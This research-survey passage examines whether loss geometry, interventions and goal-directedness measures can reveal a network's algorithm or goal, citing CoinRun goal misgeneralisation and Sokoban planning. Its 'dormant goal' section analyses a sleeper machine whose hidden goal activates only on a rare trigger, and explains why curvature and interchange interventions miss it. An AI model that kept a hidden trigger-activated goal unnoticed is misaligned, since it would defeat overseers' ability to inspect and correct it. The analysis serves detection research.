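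More recent evidence supports a link between learning speed and internal structure. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares four networks that had learned modular addition under different training rules. Two had developed concentrated circuits and two had developed distributed ones. Each network was then retrained on subtraction five times. The networks with concentrated circuits took an average of 536 and 616 epochs (passes through the training data), and those with distributed circuits took 1,408 and 1,572. Every run from a distributed circuit was slower than every run from a concentrated one, whichever rule had produced the circuit.

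On multiplication, all four networks took 1,800 to 2,020 epochs, while a network trained from scratch took 1,200. Earlier training can therefore slow later learning as well as speed it up. It is less clear that these times show which algorithm a network implements. If a distributed circuit carries out the same steps as a concentrated one but spreads them over more units, learning speed depends on more than the algorithm.

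Morrison accepts the stranger consequence that the algorithm depends on the learning rule. Two networks with identical weights could implement different algorithms if their owners would retrain them differently. This is awkward for a claim about what a network is doing now, but less so for a claim about how it will respond to further training. The definition doesn't help with new inputs in Morrison's own example, because 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) give the same answer for every number.

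## Loss-geometry measurements in trained transformers

Researchers can study the shape of the loss around a trained network's weights without a candidate algorithm, which they would need to test whether the network carries out an algorithm's steps. They can sample the loss even in networks far too large for an exhaustive search of circuits.

The definitions of λ and susceptibility also apply to transformers, because they need only a loss function, a prior and a choice of components. The transformer's weights replace the Turing machine's code, and its forward pass (the calculation of a prediction from a text) replaces the universal machine. The theorem that links the loss to error syndromes doesn't apply, because a transformer's weights have no list of possible misreads. No theorem yet links a change in the weights to a step of an algorithm.

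*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) proves the weaker result that changing one component's weights has the same effect on the predictions as keeping the weights and overwriting the component's output with what the changed weights would produce. Every such weight change therefore corresponds to an intervention on activations. The converse can fail, because values copied from a run on another input need not come from any single change of weights. The result also does not show what the overwritten activation represents.

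### Sampling near the trained weights

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions, so researchers estimate λ from an average loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which covers Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, uses the estimate

λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*)).

Here w\* stands for the trained weights, and E averages over random weights w near them, drawn with a probability density proportional to

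exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

The number nβ sets how strongly the draws favour a low loss, and γ sets how closely they stay to w\*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) generates the draws with a version of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Sampling starts from the trained weights, and each update combines a small step downhill on the loss, a pull back towards w\*, and random noise.

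A single direction shows why this average estimates λ. Suppose the loss rises by ½μu² at a distance u from the trained weights, and γ is zero. The draws then have variance 1/(nβμ), so the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, however steep the bowl is. A completely flat direction gives 0, and one where the loss rises as u⁴ gives 1/4, just as in λ itself. But if γ is above zero, the bowl gives

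½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ),

which is only 1/4 when γ equals nβμ. The estimate then depends on the steepness of each direction as well as on the kind of flatness that λ measures.

Researchers estimate susceptibilities from similar samples. For an attention head, they vary only that head's weights and compare the change in overall loss with the change in loss on one token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. A negative value, relative to the head's average, means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token. Each head needs its own samples, which they consider the main obstacle to studying larger models.

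The results depend heavily on the sampler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates of λ for the same trained model varied log-linearly with γ, so estimates are comparable only if they use the same settings. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that standard SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate numbers when its steps are too large. A version that adapts the step size to each weight works over a wider range and fails visibly by returning no number.

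Ji and colleagues found worse problems in Pythia-1B. They ran the sampler on five components and on the whole model, at four points in training, using a bracket-completion task. With standard settings, weights typically moved by three to seven times their own size, and no run ended at weights that preserved the model's original predictions. Although λ can't be negative, its estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. The trained weights did not minimize the loss on this narrow task, and the sampler had moved to weights with a lower loss.

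When the loss had much less influence on the sampling, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, about as bad as guessing at random among its 50,304 tokens. Keeping the samples close enough to preserve the predictions required a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss hardly influenced them. An average over such damaged networks, or over samples hardly influenced by the loss, is poor evidence about how the trained network works. This may be less of a problem in smaller models, but a claim about local geometry needs a check that the samples stayed close to the trained weights.

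### Recovering a known circuit

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. Earlier work had found an induction circuit in it, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit makes "cat" more probable as the next token. Heads in the first layer keep track of the current and previous tokens, and two induction heads in the second layer use this information to find what followed the earlier "the".

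They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections and computed a susceptibility for every token and head. After putting each head's values on the same scale, they applied principal component analysis to each layer. The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All heads contributed to it in the same direction, and it mainly separated the starts of words from their ends.

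The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the induction circuit's heads from all the others, and did so in all four models trained from different starting points. In the data, this component contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. A third component picked out five heads, three of which ablation had already linked to closing brackets.

Finding the induction circuit from such a small share of the variation is a success, since the analysis did not use the heads' labels, but the result depends on how the data are prepared. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) found that without the common scale for each head, the second component mostly separated the first layer from the second, and the circuit was less clear. The grouping also puts the circuit's heads together without showing that the first-layer heads supply information to the induction heads, or what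 that information is.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same model through training. They plotted tokens by their susceptibilities and saw repeated sequences separate from the rest as the induction circuit formed. They also found a group they called the "spacing fin", in which tokens are ordered by the number of spaces before them. They compare their reasoning to "guilt by association" in genetics, where genes that respond together probably work together, and they associate the fin with counting spaces. A counter could produce this pattern, but so could a head that responds more strongly to a longer blank stretch.

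### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They sampled 780,000 tokens in context from 13 text collections and represented each token by its susceptibilities across the attention heads. An algorithm then found 510 clusters, which are sets of tokens that have many close neighbours inside the set and few outside it. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their tokens.

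The clusters often follow a token's role rather than its spelling. An asterisk that means multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks italics. An opening bracket in "f(x)" is separate from one that labels a list option, such as "(a)". Conversely, the letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. A cluster matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and inactive on those of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, which may have affected the match rate. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading the matches as a one-to-one correspondence,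 because each token belongs to at most one cluster but can have several active features.

Their theory explains why clusters form. It breaks the statistics of text into patterns called modes, such as the tendency of a capital letter to follow a full stop. A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes, minus a constant, and the weights depend only on the text. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar statistical reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. They stand out as a cluster if the model responds strongly to the mode they share.

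This explanation also limits what a cluster can reveal about a model's algorithm. The modes belong to the data, so two models that handle the same mode with different algorithms could both produce the cluster. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters from Pythia-14M stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is good evidence that these models respond to the same patterns, but not that they process them in the same way. When they repeated the search on the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling is harder in larger models or because these models respond to more patterns at once.

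### Changing the data to change the structure

A susceptibility predicts how a measured quantity responds to a shift in the data, so one can also work backwards from a desired response to a shift. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. If dh is a small change in the weights given to the training examples, and χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, the measured quantities change by

dμ = χ dh.

For a desired dμ, they choose the smallest dh that produces it, or comes as close as possible.

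Their first experiment used the component that had identified the induction circuit. They retrained the small transformer with the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner. Ordinary models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. This confirms that the component tracks something that matters for the circuit, but the test is not very demanding, since removing the repeated sequences from the training signal removes most of the benefit of learning to continue them.

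The second experiment trained networks to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit every training example: "Nested" checks the order, and "Equal-Count" only compares the totals. Only Equal-Count accepts the excluded strings, so testing a network on them shows which rule it has learned.

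Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected λ in networks that had learned each rule. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))", raised λ for Nested. They added more of these "almost nested" strings to the training data, along with "almost equal" strings that should raise λ for Equal-Count. Both rules reject all the added strings, but if training favours a lower λ, the additions should still change which rule networks learn.

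They trained 100 networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | favour Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | favour Nested | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, but one did not come from the predicted change in λ. The "almost equal" strings should have raised λ for Equal-Count, but λ fell for both kinds of network, and fell more for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory of small changes. They also note that it is only a hypothesis that gradient descent favours the same solutions as Bayesian inference.

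This is the strongest evidence so far that loss geometry can help predict behaviour on new inputs, since the added strings gave no direct information about the excluded ones. But Nested and Equal-Count are different functions that agree on the training data, so the experiment doesn't test whether loss geometry can distinguish two algorithms for the same function, such as two ways of checking nesting. It also began with networks whose behaviour on the excluded strings was already known.

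*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to reward models, which score a language model's candidate answers. A reward model may have learned to favour long answers. The paper treats this bias as a property of how the model computes its score, assumes that the local loss geometry reflects it, and reweights the training data to correct it.

### Geometry and a circuit in Pythia-1B

For larger language models, researchers had lacked a circuit identified independently of the loss geometry that they could use to check it. Ji and colleagues identified one in Pythia-1B for completing nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )". Using only interventions and related tools, they assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which process each position in the text separately). Early components encode the brackets and update a record of which ones are open. Later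 components read which type of bracket must close next and raise the probability of the correct closing bracket.

Removing the directions that carried the record of open brackets reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of the same number of directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This result provides evidence about what particular activations represent, which none of the geometric measurements does.

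For the geometry measurements, the researchers stopped letting the sampler move freely and considered only weights at which the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. At 154 points in training, they varied each of the 144 components separately, measured how fast the predictions changed, and compared the results with the effect of setting that component's output to zero. One measure, total curvature, sums the curvature over all directions. Another, the count, gives each direction a value of up to 1/2, depending on how its curvature compares with a threshold, and is conceptually closer to λ than total curvature is.

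| Comparison with the effect of removing a component | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Estimated λ in the final model, bracket task | 0.64 |
| Estimated λ in the final model, brackets in natural text | 0.16 |
| Changes in total curvature, with changes in the same component's effect | 0.51 |
| Changes in total curvature, with changes in the median effect across the model | 0.50 |
| Changes in the count, 118 components outside the circuit | 0.47 |
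| Changes in the count, 26 components of the circuit | 0.09 |

The figures for changes compare neighbouring points in training and adjust for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The agreement of 0.51 is barely higher than the 0.50 below it. Most of the agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares, so it is weak evidence of what a particular component does.

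The count is more specific to each component but does not reflect the growth of the circuit. Ji and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a component outputs s times a weight θ, whose trained value is 1, and the loss is ½s²(θ − 1)². Then λ is 1/2 for every s above zero, but setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2. This increase is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10, so the component can become 10,000 times as important without any change in λ.

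Curvature also fails to match the effect of removing a group of components together. The eight heads in the first layer duplicate one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in their summed curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in that sum, but only 0.03 with changes in the joint effect. A measure of how two components influence each other did somewhat better. Its correlation with the part of their joint effect that separate removals miss was 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs.

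Very little of this evidence depends on what distinguishes singular learning theory from ordinary curvature. In the region that preserved the predictions, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At the final checkpoint, the estimate of λ ranked the components almost exactly as total curvature did, with a correlation of 0.997. The flatter directions that error correction produces in Turing machines would appear as departures from a quadratic loss. When measured at a high β, such departures typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate.

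The count did not converge either. It grew by a factor of about four or more with each tenfold reduction in the threshold, because the directions don't divide clearly into steep and flat. The true λ is exactly defined for a given loss function, but these measurements don't come close to determining its value for Pythia-1B.

### Groupings or algorithms

Researchers who measure loss geometry mostly present it as a companion to circuit discovery. Wang and Murfet contrast methods that study a model's "state", such as circuits and sparse autoencoders, with susceptibilities, which measure its "sensitivity" to the data. Gordon and colleagues hope their method will be a useful complement to existing ones. Ji and colleagues say more explicitly that loss geometry alone can't identify the computation behind a change.

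Judged by the five requirements, the transformer experiments have found groupings of tokens and components, not algorithms. None of them compares networks that compute the same function in known, different ways, as Snikkers and colleagues did with automata. Modular addition would be a good next test, because networks learn it by several methods that researchers have described. The measurements also don't exclude arbitrary algorithms, because they don't identify any algorithm. People interpret the groupings afterwards, and a cluster of multiplication signs is compatible with many ways of multiplying.

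Estimates of λ also depend on the choice of coordinates, although its exact value does not. When Ji and colleagues stopped scaling perturbations to the typical size of each set of weights, the estimates' correlation with removal effects rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on the bracket task and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the size of the perturbations, so the coordinates may not account for the whole difference. Either way, a researcher could report strong or weak agreement for the same network depending on a choice unrelated to its algorithm.

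Researchers can measure loss geometry, and some results are very stable once the settings are fixed. On a fresh set of bracket strings, each component's curvature followed almost the same course through training, with a correlation of 0.997. This makes loss geometry more useful for choosing which components to study than for determining what a network does. Ji and colleagues suggest using it during training to detect when and where a mechanism forms. Researchers could then intervene on those components to find out what they compute.

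## What a claim about a model's goal has to show

People often ask what algorithm a network implements because they want to know whether it pursues a goal. If it does, the goal may predict its actions in situations that nobody has tested. But "this model has goal G" can mean three different things:

- The model behaves as if it pursued G.
- The model contains a state that represents G.
- That state selects the model's actions, through a process that would select different actions if circumstances changed.

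A claim that a model has a goal can be a behavioural claim, a representational claim or a selection claim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance requires only the behavioural claim, because it says we may treat a system as having goals whenever this helps us predict what it does. The representational claim can be true without the selection claim. For example, a language model that summarises a story about a thief may represent the thief's goal, although it isn't choosing its words in order to steal anything.

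### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a utility function, which gives each outcome a score.
2. For every average score that is possible, find the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that achieves it and is otherwise as random as it can be.
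3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, and subtract the accuracy of a random guess. Accuracy here means the average logarithm of the probability given to the action that occurred.

Their example is a mouse in a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. Getting the cheese scores +1 and missing it scores −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor assigns that choice a probability of 0.8, and its accuracy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has accuracy log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG, the difference between the two, is 0.19. MEG reaches its maximum of 0.69 if the mouse always goes to the cheese. It is just as high if the mouse always avoids the cheese, because the utility function predicts that behaviour equally well.

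The result depends on which outcomes the utility function may score. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. MEG also covers only the situations in which the system acted.

### Two goals that fit the same training

If a lamp in the corridor always stands on the same side as the cheese during training, a mouse that always walks to that side has a MEG of 0.69 for both "reach the cheese" and "reach the lamp". Its training behaviour is therefore not evidence for one goal over the other.

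When the cheese is on the left and the lamp is on the right, the two goals predict different moves, and the mouse goes right, to the lamp. If one run in ten is like this, MEG stays at 0.69 for the lamp and falls to 0.37 for the cheese.

The new input distinguishes between these two goals, but not between all possible goals. The mouse's moves also fit "go right unless the cheese and the lamp are both on the left". In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or only to have it. For any goal described by a list of conditions, one can add another condition and ask which of the two goals the system has. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, since someone still has to decide which goals count as different, and they conclude that goal-directedness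 isn't an objective measure.

They seem right about the number, which depends on a choice of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues accept. But a claim about a goal need not be arbitrary. Someone who says that the mouse wants the cheese and not the lamp is predicting that it will go to the cheese when the two are in different places, and that prediction can be wrong.

A mouse that fails to reach the cheese may lack the ability rather than the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a later measure by Tom Everitt and co-workers that first estimates what a system can do in controlled tests, then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. Beliefs also make behaviour harder to interpret, since a mouse that walks away from cheese may dislike it or may wrongly expect to find it on the other side. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation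 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and co-workers that such gaps between a system's model of the world and the actual world strictly limit what its behaviour can reveal about its goals. They also cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly, but they think language models are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

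In their own approach, they compare a language model's moves through a grid with the best route, and also train probes to decode the model's position, the goal's location and the planned moves from the model's activations. This gives evidence about the representational claim as well as the behavioural one, although a probe alone can't show that the model uses what the probe decodes.

### Would the actions change if their effects did?

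*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions affected the world differently. This definition is closer to the selection claim.

"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice that chooses left or right and ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the opposite side 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will now choose left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it isn't an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

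The definition can also separate ends from means, which is difficult for MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG for that state is at least as high as for the outcome. A mouse that wants cheese therefore has at least as high an MEG for standing on the cheese's square as for getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues would break the link between the square and the cheese, for instance by giving the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

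Awkwardly, the definition leads Kenton and colleagues to count the training process as an agent, but in general not the trained policy. Training in a different environment would have produced a different network, but the network can't adapt once its weights are fixed. Similarly, a thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known it would.

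A language model with fixed weights is a less clear-cut case, because its prompt can describe what has changed. A researcher could reverse the controls of a simulated corridor, describe the change in the prompt, and see whether the model reverses its moves. A reversal would support a selection claim about the model itself, at least for changes that a prompt can convey. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies every agent, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can alter each part of the world in any way. Tests on an actual model will not fully satisfy either assumption.

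How a system adapts is also evidence of what it knows. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that recovers the causal structure of an environment from an agent's best policies under many interventions. The algorithm mixes two versions of the environment in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the best decision changes. But it takes the utility function as an input, so it can recover the agent's knowledge only when the goal is already known.

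### The same corridor, inside the machine

Suppose a small machine controls the mouse. It reads the cheese's side and remembers it, then reads the lamp's side and moves. Two versions of the machine differ only in rows that training never uses:

| Remembered side of the cheese | Lamp | In training | Cheese machine goes | Lamp machine goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | left | left |
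| right | right | yes | right | right |
| left | right | no | left | right |
| right | left | no | right | left |

The two machines compute the same function on the training inputs, so we can't tell from their outputs there whether a machine seeks the cheese or the lamp. The function on all four inputs would settle that behavioural question, but not whether anything inside the machine represents the cheese.

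Both machines contain such a state, the remembered side. If we replace it with a random side on the training inputs, the cheese machine is wrong half the time and the lamp machine is always right. A search for circuits would therefore include the memory in the cheese machine's circuit and leave it out of the lamp machine's. This would identify a component that the behaviour depends on, but it wouldn't show what the component stands for, because in training the remembered side matches both the lamp's side and the cheese's.

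An interchange intervention can separate the two goals without any new inputs. We take the memory from a run with both objects on the right and copy it into a run with both on the left. The machine's memory now holds "right", while its input shows the lamp on the left. The cheese machine goes right and the lamp machine goes left. Geiger and colleagues connect representation with this kind of causal role, in which a state gets its content from its causes and effects.

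Yet neither machine has a state that represents its *goal*. The rows of the table fix the goal, and the memory only records where the cheese is. A machine with a goal variable would first read an instruction, "cheese" or "lamp", and store it. In causal abstraction, we can describe this machine with an algorithm that stores the target in a variable G and always moves to the target's side. If we then copy the stored instruction from a "lamp" run into a "cheese" run, the mouse should go to the lamp instead.

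This test works only if the goal differs between runs, because otherwise there is no different value to copy. A failed search for a goal variable is therefore weak evidence that a network has no goal, since training may have built a fixed goal into the weights. A successful search can also mislead if the translation is unrestricted, because Sutter and colleagues' lookup-table construction would work just as well for an algorithm with an invented goal.

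Linear logic has no built-in notion of representation. Its types distinguish a truth value from a function, but not a fact about cheese from a fact about a lamp. It also has no built-in environment in which an output has consequences, which the test of Kenton and colleagues requires. One could write the corridor as a second program and join it to the first with a cut, but the person doing the encoding would then be choosing the corridor.

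The derivative does reflect some of what matters for selection. Suppose that when the cheese is on the left, the machine stores "right" with probability a. When both objects are on the left, the cheese machine then goes the wrong way with probability a, while the lamp machine still goes left. If this is the only possible error and the two training inputs are equally likely, the loss H is a²/2 around the cheese machine and 0 around the lamp machine. So loss geometry, too, can distinguish two goals that training behaviour can't, though a person still has to label them "cheese" and "lamp".

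### A dormant goal

In the corridor, a single misread was enough to make the machine use an otherwise unused row. A single misread may not be enough to reveal a goal. Suppose training includes all four combinations of sides, but every lamp is white. Two new machines both go to the cheese whenever the lamp is white. When the lamp is red, one still goes to the cheese, but the other, the sleeper, goes to the lamp.

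The theorems of Murfet and Troiani imply that the sleeper's second goal can be invisible in the local shape of the loss. They do not discuss goals, so what follows is an inference from their results:

1. No correct run on a training input uses the rows for red lamps.
2. A single misread in one of those rows therefore changes no answer, and the row's influence functions are zero on every training input.
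3. The Hessian averages products of influence functions, so every entry that involves such a row is zero.

The loss is thus flat to second order in the directions of the dormant rows, whatever they contain. The goal can still affect the Hessian, because a misread elsewhere can lead a run into a dormant row, as it did for the cheese machine. The result then depends on what the row contains, so the row's contents can change the Hessian in the direction of that misread.

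What matters is the smallest number of misreads, k, that leads any training run into the dormant rows. Let P₁ and P₂ be the error probabilities of two noisy machines that differ only in those rows. Every pattern with fewer than k errors has the same effect in both, so P₁ − P₂ has no terms below order k. The difference between their losses is

H₁ − H₂ = E[(P₁ − P₂)(P₁ + P₂)],

and P₁ + P₂ has no constant term, because both machines are correct when nothing goes wrong. The losses therefore agree up to and including order k. If k is 1, the Hessians may differ. If k is 2 or more, they are identical.

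The detectA machine provides a case with k = 2. Suppose its only inputs are B and BB, which it should reject. The row that accepts a string when the machine finds an A is then dormant. Compare this machine with one that never accepts anything. No single misread can put an A under the head at the second step, but Murfet and Troiani note that two can. One makes the machine write an A over the B, and the other makes it stay on that square instead of moving right. The two machines therefore have the same Hessian on these inputs, and they first differ in their third derivatives.

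### Looking beyond second order

Whether higher-order terms help distinguish the sleeper from the honest machine depends on the noise. If only the remembered states are noisy, as in the experiments on automata, misreads can never put a red lamp on the tape, so the two machines have the same loss to every order and the same susceptibilities for every training string. If the machine can also write a wrong symbol and fail to move on, two misreads are enough to put a red lamp on the tape, and the losses can differ from the third order onwards.

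Such terms are hard to measure. If each misread has a probability of about 0.01, a third-order term is typically a hundred times smaller than a second-order one. Ji and colleagues found hardly any departure from a quadratic loss in Pythia-1B.

A wider input distribution is more useful. Once the inputs include a red lamp on the opposite side from the cheese, the sleeper's dormant rows become active and can affect the loss. But on those inputs we can also watch the sleeper walk to the lamp. If the correct answer is the cheese, the sleeper gets it wrong and is no longer a minimum of the loss. Geometry may help explain how the machine does this, but we have already found the goal with an ordinary test.

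It is hard to know which inputs to include. If the trigger is a specific string of 20 binary symbols, it is one of 1,048,576 possibilities, and a random sample of 10,000 strings has only about a 1% chance of including it.

### The matching blind spot of interchange interventions

An interchange intervention can supply only values that occur in some run. If all the runs use training inputs, the remembered side is "left" or "right" and the lamp is white. No combination of these values uses a row for a red lamp. The sleeper and the honest machine therefore give the same answers after every such intervention, and both match the algorithm "go to the cheese" perfectly. Repeating the procedure with values from runs that already contain an intervention doesn't distinguish them either.

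So these interventions can expose a goal that becomes active when familiar values occur in a new combination, as with the cheese and lamp machines, but they miss a goal that becomes active only with a value no examined input produces. Exact transformation allows interventions with other values, but constructive abstraction does not require them. A researcher could force an internal variable to take a value it has never had, but choosing that value is hard without knowing the trigger, and any strange behaviour that follows may come from a state that no real input could cause.

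The dormant rows of a Turing machine can be found by reading its table. A neural network can also have dormant parts, but it has no such table to read. Suppose a unit computes max(0, n), and n is below zero on every input in a finite set. The unit then outputs 0 on all of them. Small changes to its incoming and outgoing weights leave every answer the same, so the loss on those inputs is exactly flat in those directions. An interchange intervention on the unit between two of these inputs also has no effect, because it replaces 0 with 0.

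Neither method could detect a goal that depended entirely on such units until an input switched them on. But a language model might not keep a goal so separate, because many models use smooth activation functions that are rarely exactly zero, and the same weights often serve several purposes. A dormant goal that shares weights with everyday behaviour may leave traces when the model processes ordinary inputs, and their strength depends on the network.

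## Experiments on networks with known or suspected goals

Some trained networks have behaved like the mouse that walks to the lamp when the cheese is elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it always stood at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training equally well.

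When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The network got the coin in 59.13% of them. In the other 41% or so, it ran past the coin, died or got stuck. Because the coin often lies on the way, a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points came from the network's skill at avoiding hazards. They also show the network jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it.

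The coin may still have had some influence. Langosco and colleagues found that their network missed the coin less often than a player who couldn't see it would.

A few training levels that separate the two goals make a large difference. When 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues found that the network ran past the coin far less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for a network to collect coins anywhere.

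### Two goals in one network

The CoinRun network has two outputs. The "actor" chooses the moves, and the "critic" estimates how much reward will follow, which guides the actor's training. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimate.

Langosco and colleagues then let the character pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so someone who took that estimate as the network's goal would have expected the character to stop there. The actor instead kept moving the character right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. The actor's moves therefore fit a different target from the one the critic represents.

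The main result supports only a claim about how the network behaves on new inputs, and it relies on none of the three definitions of "the algorithm". Langosco and colleagues also define having a goal in terms of behaviour. They compare two explanations of a run, one in which the player tries to maximise some reward and one in which it follows an arbitrary fixed rule, and attribute a goal if the first makes the run more probable.

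They tried this definition in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that runs heading for the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.07 for runs that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. But the runs came from rules the researchers wrote, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

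A player's moves don't show whether it planned its route. Sokoban is a good game for studying planning because the player has to push boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in model of how the boxes move. The network has three layers, which repeat their calculation three times before each move, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

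Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from a square's 32 numbers, the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, and their predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves, the predictions improved over the 15 extra rounds of calculation, as expected if the network was refining a plan.

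To test whether the plan guided the moves, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the first step of the long route to the activations for the appropriate square. An intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates and, for comparison, the rates for random directions of similar size.

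| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random directions | Box's route | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely from one set to the next, but their averages are well below those for the probes' directions.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler description of a network with the same architecture. They didn't need probes, because single channels (one number per square) held the plan. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as part of the plan. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with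 10.5% for the other 37. When they did the same to a random 37 of the 59, to match the size of the other group, the share fell by 41.3%.

They also traced much of the planning method to the weights. Some weights start paths at the boxes and the targets, and others extend these paths one square at a time in both directions. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

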